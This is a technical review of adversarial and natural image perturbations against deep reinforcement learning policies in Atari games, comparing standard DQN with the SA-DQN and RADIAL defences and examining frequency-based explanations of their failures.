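### Adversarial changes that carry over to other frames and games

An adversarial change is usually described as made to measure for one frame and one network. The experiments in Korkmaz's 2022 paper show that some of them work far more widely. The procedure was simple:

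1. Pick a random frame from a random playthrough and compute an adversarial direction for it.
2. Scale that pattern of pixel changes to a fixed l2 length.
3. Add the same pattern to every frame of a different playthrough, or of a different game.

Korkmaz chose the length so that Gaussian noise of equal length would do little harm. The impacts were:

| Change | BankHeist | RoadRunner | JamesBond | CrazyClimber | TimePilot | Pong |
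|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, new for every frame | 0.646 | 0.821 | 0.098 | 0.750 | 0.815 | 0.995 |
| Elastic-net, from one frame | 0.764 | 0.961 | 0.612 | 0.980 | 0.517 | 1.000 |
| Elastic-net, from another game | 0.496 | 0.816 | 0.910 | 0.993 | 0.312 | 0.946 |
| Carlini and Wagner, new for every frame | 0.694 | 0.876 | 0.038 | 0.646 | 0.334 | 1.000 |
| Carlini and Wagner, from one frame | 0.118 | 0.649 | 0.019 | 0.956 | 0.228 | 1.000 |
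| Carlini and Wagner, from another game | 0.022 | 0.919 | 0.304 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.966 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.054 | 0.031 | 0.045 |

With the elastic-net method, repeating one pattern did more damage than using a new pattern for every frame in five of the six games. Patterns from another game also did much more damage than noise in all six. The Carlini and Wagner patterns transferred less reliably, and those taken from another game did no more damage than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. The way an attacker computes a pattern therefore affects how well it transfers between games.

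Korkmaz reports in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about the same experiments, that the visual similarity of two games did not predict how much damage a pattern from one would do in the other.

A simple model explains how one pattern can work in many frames. Consider a linear policy, which gives each action a list of pixel weights and scores the action by multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the results. Call the list for action a w_a, and suppose action b is harmful. Adding ε × w_b to the frame raises b's score by ε‖w_b‖². It raises every other action's score by less than ε × α × ‖w_b‖², where α is a number below 1 that limits how similar two lists can be. Action b therefore gains more than

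ε × (1 − α) × ‖w_b‖²

on each of its rivals, whatever the frame shows. If the best action never leads b by more than d, the policy will choose b in every frame once this gain reaches d.

For example, if ‖w_b‖ is 1, α is 0.5 and d is 0.1, a change of length 0.2 is enough. A random change of the same length would typically shift an action's score by only 0.2/84, or about 0.002. Deep networks are not linear, so the same thing may not happen in them, but the repeated patterns in JamesBond and CrazyClimber did push the agents mainly towards one action.

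Huang and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations made for one network also harmed other networks trained separately on the same game. They did less harm than perturbations made for the network under attack, and less still when the two networks were trained by different methods. Korkmaz later found that perturbations also transfer to policies trained to resist attacks.

These results weaken the distinction between adversarial and policy-independent changes. An attacker can compute a pattern from one frame and one network, then add it to a different policy's frames without access to that policy's weights or further calculation. Like a blur, the pattern does not depend on the second policy. But it still came from a network with similar training, so a tester should report its origin and exclude the source network from the results.

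### Whether sensitive directions are abundant

Korkmaz concludes from the five-game comparison that high-sensitivity directions are common, reasoning that six simple changes designed without any knowledge of the network would not otherwise do as much damage as an optimised attack.

A random direction is unlikely to be harmful, as the results for Gaussian noise show. There could still be many harmful directions, however, because an 84-by-84 frame has 7,056 dimensions. A random change of length 1 typically has only 1/84 of its length along any given direction. Even if there were 100 harmful directions at right angles to one another, only about 12 percent of the random change's length would lie in the space they span.

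Changes such as blur and brightness are also much larger in pixel terms than typical adversarial ones. Korkmaz's brightness setting for Pong raises the background by 101 grey levels, an l2 distance of about 8,500 over the whole frame. The A2C policy in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lost every point in Pong when no pixel changed by more than about two levels, a distance of at most about 170. If a policy fails only after a change fifty times as large, it is not especially sensitive in that direction, even if the changed frame still looks playable to a person.

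The JamesBond result is better evidence for Korkmaz's conclusion, because a faint brightness change removed most of the score in that game. The transfer results also support it, because a harmful direction found in one setting often does harm in others.

Six hand-picked changes are not enough to estimate what share of all possible changes is harmful. For that, a tester would have to define a large family of plausible changes, sample from it at random and count the failures. The evidence so far supports only the conclusion that several quite different everyday changes, found with little or no search, can ruin a standard policy's performance in these games.

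### What each test can establish

If a policy keeps its full score under all six named changes, the tester knows only that it handles those changes at those strengths. A seventh change or an adversarial perturbation of two grey levels might still make it fail. An average over the six also depends on which changes the tester included. To predict performance in practice from that average, the tester needs some idea of how often each change will occur.

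A failed attack also proves little, because a better attack might succeed. Checking every image within the limit would rule this out, but there are far too many. If each pixel can stay the same or move up or down by one grey level, an 84-by-84 frame has 3^7,056 versions, a number with more than 3,300 digits. A guarantee therefore requires a mathematical bound on the network's output over the whole lp ball.

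Such a bound covers every change inside the ball, including those no tester has thought of, but none outside it, where most of the named changes lie.

A test that ruins the score is easier to interpret. If a single adversarial perturbation does this, it proves that the policy is not robust at that size. That matters a great deal if someone could tamper with the input, but it may not matter much for a game agent that no attacker can reach. A single rotation that leaves the game playable but ruins the score proves that the policy can fail without an attacker, for example because a camera is crooked.

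Neither result shows how a policy will handle an image that is convincing but false. The repainting attack by Sun and colleagues, which alters decision-relevant content, defeated defences that had withstood blur and rotation. In Pong, the DMBP defence scored 14.6 with a one-degree rotation, but −14 or lower when the attack altered every frame. Even a perfect player who trusts the screen will miss if the screen shows the ball in the wrong place, so this test instead measures whether the whole system can recognise and correct false information.

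One advantage of named changes over pixel attacks is that a tester can search a whole family of them almost completely. Trying every rotation from −3 to 3 degrees in steps of 0.1 takes 61 settings, or 610 games at ten games each. The lowest score is a good estimate of the worst case for any constant tilt in that range. It does not cover a tilt that changes from frame to frame, because picking a new angle at every step creates too many combinations to test.

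## What the test shows about policies trained to resist attacks

The training methods SA-DQN and RADIAL make a policy much harder to fool with adversarial perturbations. Korkmaz claims that they also make it worse than a standard policy at handling ordinary changes to the frames, such as brightening, rotation or compression. The evidence is one table and one set of severity sweeps, and a rerun published in 2025 supports only part of the claim.

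### How SA-DQN works

One defence is to attack the agent during training so that it learns from the altered frames. When Zhang and colleagues tried an existing version of this in Pong, the policy scored only 10.1 on clean frames and still lost every point under attack.

Their own method, SA-DQN (short for state-adversarial DQN), adds a penalty to the usual training loss. For each frame s in a training batch, the penalty is

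max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

Here a* is the action with the highest value on the clean frame, and c is a small positive constant. B(s) is the lp ball around s, which in the Atari experiments contains every frame whose pixels all lie within one grey level of the original. The inner part finds the frame in B(s) where the value of another action is highest relative to that of a*. If the other action has the higher value on that frame, the penalty is positive. If a* still leads by 0.05 and c is 0.1, the penalty is −0.05, and training can lower it further by widening the lead. Once the lead reaches 0.1, the penalty stays at −0.1 and no longer influences the network.

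No program can check every frame in the ball, so Zhang and colleagues built two versions. One searches for the worst frame by projected gradient descent and may miss it. The other uses convex relaxation, which replaces the network with a simpler function that provably bounds its output, so the computed worst case is at least as bad as the real one.

The two versions of SA-DQN behave differently. Zhang and colleagues measure an action certification rate, the share of actions in a game that they can prove no allowed perturbation would change. In Pong, the gradient version kept its perfect score of 21 under attack, but its certification rate was zero because the bounds were too loose to certify any action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a rate of 1.000 for an SA-DQN policy in the same game. The name "SA-DQN" alone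 may refer to either version.

### How RADIAL works

Oikarinen and colleagues introduced RADIAL in that paper. The method starts from interval bound propagation, which uses little compute to bound how much a network's outputs can change when its inputs change slightly.

Suppose one unit of the network computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, and each input can shift by up to 0.004, about one grey level on a 0-to-1 scale. The output is highest, at 0.42, when x₁ rises and x₂ falls, and lowest, at 0.38, when x₁ falls and x₂ rises. The program passes the range from 0.38 to 0.42 to the next layer and continues until it has a lower and an upper bound for every action value.

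These bounds always contain the true values but are often too wide, because the calculation treats each unit's range separately. If the next layer subtracts the unit from an identical copy, the result is always zero, but the calculation gives a range from −0.04 to 0.04.

RADIAL then penalises overlap between the ranges of different actions. For the action a that the agent took and each other action y, it computes

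- Q_diff(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y))
- overlap(y) = max(0, upper bound of Q(s, y) − lower bound of Q(s, a) + ½ Q_diff(y))
- penalty = sum over y of Q_diff(y) × overlap(y)

The total loss is a weighted average of this penalty and the standard loss.

Multiplying by Q_diff makes RADIAL's penalty smaller for confusing two good actions than for confusing a good action with a bad one. For example, suppose "up" has a value of 1.0 and a lower bound of 0.9. "Stay" has a value of 0.98 and an upper bound of 1.08, so the ranges overlap heavily, but the penalty is only 0.02 × 0.19, or about 0.004. "Down" has a value of 0.4 and an upper bound of 0.95. Its range barely overlaps with that of "up", but the penalty is 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, more than fifty times as large.

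The formula from Oikarinen and colleagues is the one to implement, because Korkmaz's 2023 paper swaps the two terms of Q_diff. The swap would make the penalty zero whenever the agent took the highest-valued action.

### What the methods guarantee

Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL with a limit of one grey level and then attacked the policies at one, three and five grey levels, using projected gradient descent with ten steps. These are some of the average scores:

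| Game and policy | Clean | 1 level | 3 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, standard DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 |
| Pong, RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| BankHeist, standard DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist, SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| BankHeist, RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |

Both methods clearly do what they were designed to do, and often more, though only part of this is proven. The bounds can show that a particular frame is safe, but each new frame needs its own check. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore avoid the common name "certified defence".

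A certificate also doesn't show whether the action is good. A policy that always pressed the same button would have a certification rate of 1. In Freeway, SA-DQN had a certification rate of 1.000 and a clean score of 30.0, while the standard policy scored 33.9.

A policy can also score well under attack but have weak guarantees. In RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 when attacked at one grey level. Oikarinen and colleagues then calculated a more pessimistic score by making the agent always take the lowest-valued action that the bounds could not rule out, and the result was zero. The true worst case could be anywhere between the two scores, since the bounds may include actions that no real perturbation can cause.

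A guarantee about the whole game is harder to get. Zhang and colleagues' limit on lost reward, described in the first section, depends on the single worst state, so it becomes useless for a DQN as soon as one action can flip. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant in that limit and replaced the worst state with an average over the states the policy visits. The loss in expected discounted reward is now at most

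2/(1 − γ)² × (largest possible reward in one step) × (average change in the action probabilities).

With γ = 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, the constant rises only from about 19,800 to 20,000. But for a DQN, the average is now the share of steps on which the action can flip, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. The limit becomes informative once that share falls below 1 percent.

Most of the changes in the test lie outside the ball, the set of small perturbations that these policies are trained to resist. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, listing brightness and contrast changes as future work and warning that non-experts may read too much into words like "robustness". Zhang and colleagues are less careful, since they present their method as protection against natural measurement errors as well as attacks. Because Korkmaz's results mostly concern changes outside the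 ball, they do not contradict the mathematics of either method, but they do bear on whether the training helps or hurts there.

### The fixed-strength table

Korkmaz applied the six named changes to policies trained by all three methods in two games, at the strengths listed earlier. These are the impacts, where 1 means that the policy fell to the minimum score:

| Change | BankHeist: standard | BankHeist: SA-DQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | Pong: standard | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: RADIAL |
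|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Median blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

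(The standard policy's impacts differ slightly from those in the five-game table, although the settings are the same.)

This table barely supports the claim that standard policies are more robust. Nearly every policy collapsed, and the only four impacts below 0.95 were for adversarially trained policies. The standard policy's largest advantage is 0.038, or 1.6 points out of 42, for compression in Pong, while SA-DQN's is 0.98, for blur in BankHeist.

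The choice of strengths may have biased the results in the table. Korkmaz used the settings from the five-game comparison, which tested only standard policies. If Korkmaz originally picked those settings because they broke the standard policies, the table would make those policies look less robust than they are.

In BankHeist, SA-DQN and RADIAL had nearly the same guarantee and performed about equally well against attacks, but under blur SA-DQN lost 0.3 percent of its achievable score and RADIAL lost 98.5 percent. A tester could not have predicted this difference from their results inside the ball.

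### The severity sweeps

Korkmaz's claim therefore depends on the sweeps, which vary compression, brightness, rotation and contrast separately. Korkmaz reports that the standard policy held up better than the adversarially trained one across a wide range of settings. The brightness result is the most striking. When the brightness setting β was between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained policy lost almost all of its score, while the standard policy lost a negligible part.

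On the 0-to-255 scale, few people would notice a brightness shift of 3.1 grey levels. On a 0-to-1 scale, a shift of 3.1 would turn the whole frame white, and no policy could have kept its score. If adversarial training regularly makes policies this sensitive to brightness, the method has a serious flaw.

The discussion of the sweeps doesn't give the game or the training method behind this result, so it's hard to judge how general the result is. It can't hold everywhere, since a faint change in brightness and contrast ruined the performance of Korkmaz's standard policy in JamesBond.

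The result is also surprising given the attack scores above. Adding 3.1 to every pixel is allowed under a limit of five grey levels. RADIAL's policy in Pong kept a perfect 21 when an attacker searched for harmful changes within that limit, and both methods' policies in BankHeist kept most of their scores. If one of those policies collapsed when every pixel was brightened by 3.1 levels, the attack failed to find a simple change that does far more damage. That is possible, because the attack doesn't directly minimize the final score, but it seems unlikely.

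Korkmaz more probably tested a policy that was already weak at this distance. One candidate is SA-DQN in Pong, whose score fell from 21 to −19.8 when the attack grew from three to five grey levels. Another is the gradient version of SA-DQN in BankHeist. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, attacked both versions there at three grey levels. The relaxation version still scored 1,209, but the gradient version fell from 1,249 to 36. If that policy also collapsed under a brightness change, the result would be little evidence about RADIAL, or even about the other version of SA-DQN.

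None of this explains why the standard policy withstood the same brightening. The sweep suggests that standard policies can be insensitive to a small uniform change, at least in the game Korkmaz used, even though they fail against attacks of a single grey level.

### The 2025 rerun

Sun and colleagues applied four of the changes to a standard DQN and to SA-DQN, in Pong and Freeway. They wanted to show that their own attack was stronger, and did not set out to settle which training method was more robust. The scores were:

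| Change | Pong: standard | Pong: SA-DQN | Freeway: standard | Freeway: SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | not reported | 34.1 | not reported |
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 23 | 25 |
| Median blur | −21 | −20 | 18 | 27 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 26.6 | 21 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 26 | 24 |

SA-DQN scored higher than the standard policy in five of the eight comparisons, lower in two and the same in one. The widest gap was for brightness and contrast changes in Pong, where the standard policy lost every point and SA-DQN won by 11. Korkmaz's brightness sweep had the opposite result.

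The two comparisons that favour the standard policy are both in Freeway, but the shift comparison is uncertain because Sun and colleagues do not report SA-DQN's clean scores. If its clean Freeway score was 30.0, as Oikarinen and colleagues measured, the shift lowered SA-DQN's score by 20 percent and the standard policy's by 24 percent, so SA-DQN was slightly less sensitive. If Sun and colleagues used the gradient version, which scored 33.9 for Zhang and colleagues, SA-DQN lost 29 percent and the standard policy was less sensitive. Rotation favours the standard policy on either assumption, lowering SA-DQN's score by at least 30 percent and the standard policy's by 22 percent.

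These results probably come from very few distinct games. All eight SA-DQN scores have a standard deviation of zero, as do seven of the eight for the standard policy. That is expected at −21, the lowest possible score, but at 11 in Pong or 25 in Freeway it suggests that the policy played the same game each time. A difference of one or two points between single games is not meaningful.

### What survives both studies

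The results are most consistent for blur. SA-DQN did better than the standard policy in all four comparisons (BankHeist and Pong in Korkmaz's table, and Pong and Freeway in the rerun). The advantage was very large in BankHeist, large in Freeway and slight in the rerun of Pong, where both policies lost nearly every point. In Korkmaz's Pong test, an impact of 0.805 means a score of about −13 if the clean score was 21. Even that might be a respectable score, since the blur may have erased the ball. RADIAL did not have the same advantage in BankHeist, so the finding applies to SA-DQN, not to adversarial training in general. Korkmaz attributes differences between types of change to spatial frequency, an explanation the next section examines.

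Both studies also show that SA-DQN gives little or no protection against geometric changes. In both, it lost more than 90 percent of the achievable score in BankHeist and Pong under rotation and shift. In Freeway, it scored lower than the standard policy under both changes.

The stronger claim, that adversarial training makes policies more fragile than standard training, does not hold in general. The sweeps support it, as does rotation in Freeway, but the blur results and the rerun's brightness result in Pong contradict it.

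### Why the brightness results may disagree

Pong is the only game that both studies used to compare standard and adversarially trained policies. Even there, the tests differed in several ways:

- **Strength.** Korkmaz rotated and shifted the Pong frames further than Sun and colleagues did. Sun and colleagues do not report their brightness and contrast values. A milder setting would explain how SA-DQN could score 11 in their test and −21 in Korkmaz's, but the standard policy still collapsed at that setting, which a milder change makes harder to explain.
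- **Contrast.** Korkmaz's sweep varied brightness and contrast separately, whereas the rerun changed both at once. A policy could tolerate one and fail under the other.
- **Preprocessing.** Sun and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' code to prepare the frames, while Korkmaz used the OpenAI Gym version of the Atari games and gives few further details. The same named change may therefore have produced different images.
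- **Training.** The networks were not equally good to begin with. Sun and colleagues' standard DQN scored 680 in BankHeist and 13,500 in RoadRunner on clean frames, while the standard DQN that Oikarinen and colleagues tested scored 1,326 and 43,390. Both reach the maximum of 21 in Pong, so the clean score there can't reveal a difference.

Li and colleagues describe a common recipe in which a robust policy starts as a copy of a standard policy trained for 6 million steps, then trains for another 4.5 million. If the robust policy handles blur better, the improvement may come partly from the extra training. A fair comparison would give the standard policy the same additional training without the penalty.

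Chance could also account for much of the disagreement, since each study probably tested only one network per method and game.

Part of this could be resolved without training new policies. Zhang and colleagues have published their trained policies, and Li and colleagues were able to use official releases of both SA-DQN and RADIAL. A tester could run the brightness sweep on those policies, from −20 to 20 grey levels with contrast held fixed, and report the clean scores beside the results. That would show whether the collapse at 3.1 grey levels appears in the policies other researchers use. Determining whether the training method causes the collapse would still require training several new networks per method.

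### The 2024 restatement

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) makes the claim more strongly, concluding that adversarially trained policies are neither robust nor safe and that standard policies generalise substantially better. The paper describes itself as a short summary of earlier work. Its evidence on natural changes is the 2023 sweep figure, reprinted with no new games, networks or strengths, so citing both papers for this claim counts the same experiment twice.

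The 2024 paper also reprints results on adversarial perturbations that transfer between policies. Korkmaz computed a perturbation from a standard policy and added it to the frames given to an SA-DQN policy. Its impact was 1.0 in Pong, 0.758 in BankHeist and 0.397 in RoadRunner, compared with at most 0.061 for random noise. This is a real weakness because the attacker needed no access to the SA-DQN policy.

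The perturbation that made Korkmaz's policy fail still doesn't break the guarantee. The SA-DQN policy that Oikarinen and colleagues tested in Pong had a certification rate of 1.000 and kept its full score even in their pessimistic calculation. If Korkmaz's policy was similar, the perturbation must have changed some pixels by more than one grey level and so, like the image changes, fell outside what the guarantee covers.

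### Whether newer methods face the same test

Researchers have continued to improve robust training since Korkmaz's 2023 paper, but the three newer papers considered here measure progress with lp attacks.

Li and colleagues' method, CAR-DQN, trains the network to reduce its largest errors in estimating action values instead of its average error. They argue that a small perturbation usually leaves the best action unchanged, so a policy that was optimal on clean frames and estimated its values accurately enough would also be robust. If so, a policy can be made robust without lowering its score on clean frames, and the results are consistent with this. In RoadRunner, the relaxation version of CAR-DQN scored about 49,400 both on clean frames and under an attack that could change each pixel by up to one grey level.

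The same argument seems to apply to a slightly brighter frame, which also leaves the best action unchanged. Li and colleagues cite Korkmaz's finding that robust policies remain vulnerable to natural changes, but on Atari they report only the certification rate and results under two gradient attacks at one, three and five grey levels. Sun and colleagues tested CAR-DQN outside the perturbation ball with their repainting attack, and its Pong score fell to −20 or lower. That attack can move the game ball or other objects, so the result is little evidence of how CAR-DQN would handle brightness or blur.

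Andam and colleagues show that the penalties used by SA-DQN, RADIAL and a third method can each be derived from a bound on the gap between clean and worst-case reward. This helps explain why combining the penalties often works better than using one alone. They also adjust the penalty's weight automatically during training, raising it when the policy is not yet robust enough. Their tests use continuous control tasks with an l-infinity limit on changes to each observation.

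The other paper, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou), also from September 2026, estimates how a policy would score under attack by reweighting the games it has already played, which avoids training a separate attacker. It also uses l-infinity attacks, on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. The policy there typically receives measurements such as joint angles and speeds, so there is no picture to blur or rotate.

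They ran 2,328 trained attackers against each agent, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier work, and found that the attacker settings that harmed one agent most were often ineffective against another. An agent can therefore look robust because nobody tried the settings that would have harmed it. The same may be true of image changes. A brightness setting that ruins a standard policy might hardly affect an adversarially trained one, which could fail at a setting the standard policy handles easily.

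## Tracing why a policy fails

A low score shows that a policy fails under blur or extra brightness, but not why. Korkmaz has used two tools to look for the cause. The Fourier spectrum sorts image changes by how fine a pattern they add or remove, and the sensitivity map marks the pixels that most easily change a policy's choices.

### Splitting a frame into waves

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of brightness. It resembles the cosine transform used in image compression but covers the whole frame instead of small blocks. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles it completes across the frame. In an 84-by-84 frame, frequencies run from 0, which is uniform grey, to 42, where the brightness alternates from one pixel to the next. Smooth areas consist mostly of low frequencies, while edges and small objects also contain high ones.

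Korkmaz measures each wave in the altered frame ŝ with the standard formula:

F(u, v) = 1/(W × H) × Σ ŝ(x, y) × e^(−2πi(ux/W + vy/H))

W and H are the frame's width and height, i is the square root of −1, and the sum runs over all pixels. The wave has u cycles across the frame and v cycles down it. F(u, v) is a complex number whose size gives the wave's strength and whose angle gives its position. The energy at frequency f is then

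E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|², over all waves for which the larger of u and v is f.

A program usually numbers the waves from 0 to 83, but wave 83 is a slow wave with a frequency of −1. The tester has to subtract 84 from every number above 42 and ignore the minus sign, or E(f) will include some of the slowest waves among the fastest.

Pong's plain background of 87 has an energy of 87², or 7,569, all at frequency zero. A one-pixel ball adds equally to all 7,056 waves, but adds only about 3 units of energy in total above frequency zero. Removing the ball would therefore barely change a plot of the frame's total energy.

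### Which band each change moves

Korkmaz plotted E(f), the energy at each spatial frequency f, for original and altered frames of Riverraid. The Carlini and Wagner attack increased the energy at high frequencies, and compression reduced it. The brightness and contrast change reduced the energy at low frequencies, as did the perspective transform, which also affects high frequencies. Korkmaz classes blur, rotation and shift as high-frequency changes.

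Some of these labels depend on the setting. If no pixel clips, the changes work as follows:

| Change | Effect on the waves in the frame |
|---|---|
| Adding β to every pixel | Changes only frequency zero |
| Multiplying every pixel by α | Multiplies every wave by α |
| Median blur, compression | Weaken fine detail, though compression also adds block edges |
| Rotation | Turns the waves with the frame, with little change in frequency |
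| Shift | Moves the waves and leaves their strength the same, except for effects at the frame's edges |

Korkmaz's brightness and contrast setting for Riverraid darkens most of the screen, which lowers the energy at frequency zero. The setting for Pong raises the background pixel value from 87 to 188, which increases that energy more than fourfold. Changing brightness and contrast can therefore raise or lower low-frequency energy.

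The table also shows a weakness of E(f) as a diagnostic. A shift that makes a Pong policy lose every point hardly changes the frame's energy spectrum.

Transforming the difference between the altered and original frames into frequencies solves this problem. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 78 versions of common image changes and tested them on models that answer questions about pictures. By this measure, a brightness shift is at frequency zero, JPEG compression is mostly in the middle of the spectrum, and motion blur is at the high end. With suitable scaling, the energies at all frequencies add up to the total squared pixel change, so the spectrum shows how much of the change falls at each frequency.

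When a frame is shifted sideways by one pixel, the difference between the shifted and original frames has 4 × sin²(πu/84) times the original's energy at horizontal frequency u. This factor rises from 0.006 at the lowest nonzero frequency to 4 at the highest, so a shift mainly disturbs fine detail relative to what the frame contains, which agrees with Korkmaz's label.

### Attacks on defended policies use lower frequencies

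*Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared double DQN and SA-DQN policies in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway. Korkmaz computed Carlini and Wagner perturbations for both, limiting the change in each pixel to less than one grey level. Korkmaz then averaged E(f) over the perturbations and found that those for the SA-DQN policies had more of their energy at lower frequencies than those for the double DQN policies.

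This suggests that training against fine-grained noise shifts a policy's weakness from high-frequency to low-frequency changes. The abstract of the 2021 study presents the result as a sign of higher sensitivity to low-frequency changes, while the main text says only that such policies "may be more sensitive" to them. In the 2023 paper, Korkmaz uses the idea to explain why adversarially trained policies failed under natural changes.

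The perturbations don't establish that much, because the attack finds only the smallest change that alters an action. Suppose a fine pattern needs 0.1 grey levels to fool the standard policy and a broad pattern needs 0.3. After adversarial training, the fine pattern needs 0.9 and the broad one 0.6. The attack now finds the broad pattern instead of the fine one, even though the trained policy resists both better than before.

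SA-DQN can also train against low-frequency changes. Its lp ball includes brightening the entire frame by one grey level, which is a change at frequency zero. Training will concentrate on fine-grained perturbations if those happen to be the worst ones for a standard network, but the method doesn't require this.

The choice of frames may also matter. Korkmaz reports that the attack overcame the certified defence with perturbations within the defence's own limit. This cannot happen on a frame with a valid certificate, so the successful perturbations must come from frames without one, and these may not be typical of the defended policy.

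### How well frequency explains the game results

If the explanation is right, adversarially trained policies should handle blur and compression better than standard policies, and brightness changes worse. The blur results for SA-DQN fit this prediction, since it did better than standard training in every comparison described in the previous section. The RADIAL result in BankHeist doesn't fit, because blur removed nearly all of the achievable score for both RADIAL and the standard policy.

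Compression is a bigger problem for the explanation because it removes fine detail, as blur does, but the standard policy held up better in Korkmaz's compression sweep. The brightness sweep fits the explanation, but Sun and colleagues' brightness result in Pong is evidence against it.

Compression may affect a policy differently from blur because it adds blocking and ringing as well as removing detail. A policy that relies on coarse shapes could cope with the missing detail but still react to the added patterns. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) found a similar difference in image classifiers. A network trained with a penalty on large weights relied more on low frequencies, and it did better than the baseline on low-resolution images but worse on images with added noise.

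### Evidence from image classifiers

The frequency explanation comes from computer vision, where the evidence is more direct. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small, corrupted photographs of ten kinds of object. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent, averaged over five severities for each corruption.

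| Corruption | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 87.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 |
| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 85.4 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 |

The adversarially trained classifier was more accurate than the standard one on blur and compression, and less accurate on brightness, contrast and fog. However, it was already nine points behind on clean images. Brightness lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.3 for the standard classifier, and contrast lowered it by 10.3 points, compared with 14.0. Of the three low-frequency corruptions, only fog clearly lowered its accuracy more than the standard classifier's. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training lowered accuracy at the most severe contrast setting from 85.7 to 55.3 percent, so the result may depend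 heavily on the strength of the corruption.

Yin and colleagues also added waves of one frequency at a time, all with the same l2 norm. The standard classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves. The adversarially trained classifier resisted high-frequency waves far better but did worse on the lowest-frequency ones. When they added random noise containing only the lowest frequencies, the standard classifier made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. These tests show how the two classifiers' sensitivity compares in each frequency band, which can't be determined from the spectrum of the smallest successful attack.

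Training a classifier behind a filter that removed fine detail (high frequencies) raised its accuracy under Gaussian blur from 72.7 to 89.3 percent but lowered its accuracy under fog from 90.0 to 81.9 percent. A training schedule described in *FastDINOv2* (2025) instead made a network rely more on high frequencies, and improved its resistance to low-frequency corruptions, which include brightness, contrast and fog. These results are good evidence that the frequencies a classifier uses affect which corruptions harm it.

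Frequency still only partly explains why a policy fails. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, expecting it to cope better with fog, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3 to 46.3 percent. Two changes with identical average spectra can look completely different, because the average ignores how the waves line up. Fog is also only approximately "low-frequency". The logarithmic plots in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) show that it has energy at higher frequencies too.

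### Whether the classifier results carry over to games

Yin and colleagues found the same shift toward lower frequencies in adversarial perturbations as Korkmaz did, but later work shows that the shift depends on the image dataset. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and a smaller version of it, standard networks were already vulnerable at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated their weaknesses further in that range. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also reports that perturbations against robust models tend to be low-frequency, while the pattern for standard models varies with the dataset.

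*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) also swapped the low and high frequencies of the CIFAR-10 images. During adversarial training on the swapped images, the perturbations stayed at high frequencies. The direction in which perturbations shift in frequency therefore depends on the training images as well as the method. Atari frames, with their flat backgrounds and tiny bright objects, differ from both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

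The frequencies that make an attack effective also depend on the type of network. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, filtered attacked images to identify these frequencies. They were the middle and high frequencies in standard convolutional networks, the type that DQNs use, and the low and middle frequencies in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them to one another. Low and middle frequencies also mattered more in convolutional networks after adversarial training, which supports Korkmaz's account.

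A correlation between the frequencies a model relies on and its robustness can easily mislead. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 classifiers with the same architecture but different training. Across all 48, reliance on low frequencies did not correlate meaningfully with robustness to corruptions. Models that relied more on low frequencies were less robust among those trained adversarially, but somewhat more robust among the rest. The adversarially trained models differed mainly in the strength of the attack used in training, which could have caused both the greater reliance on low frequencies and the lower robustness.

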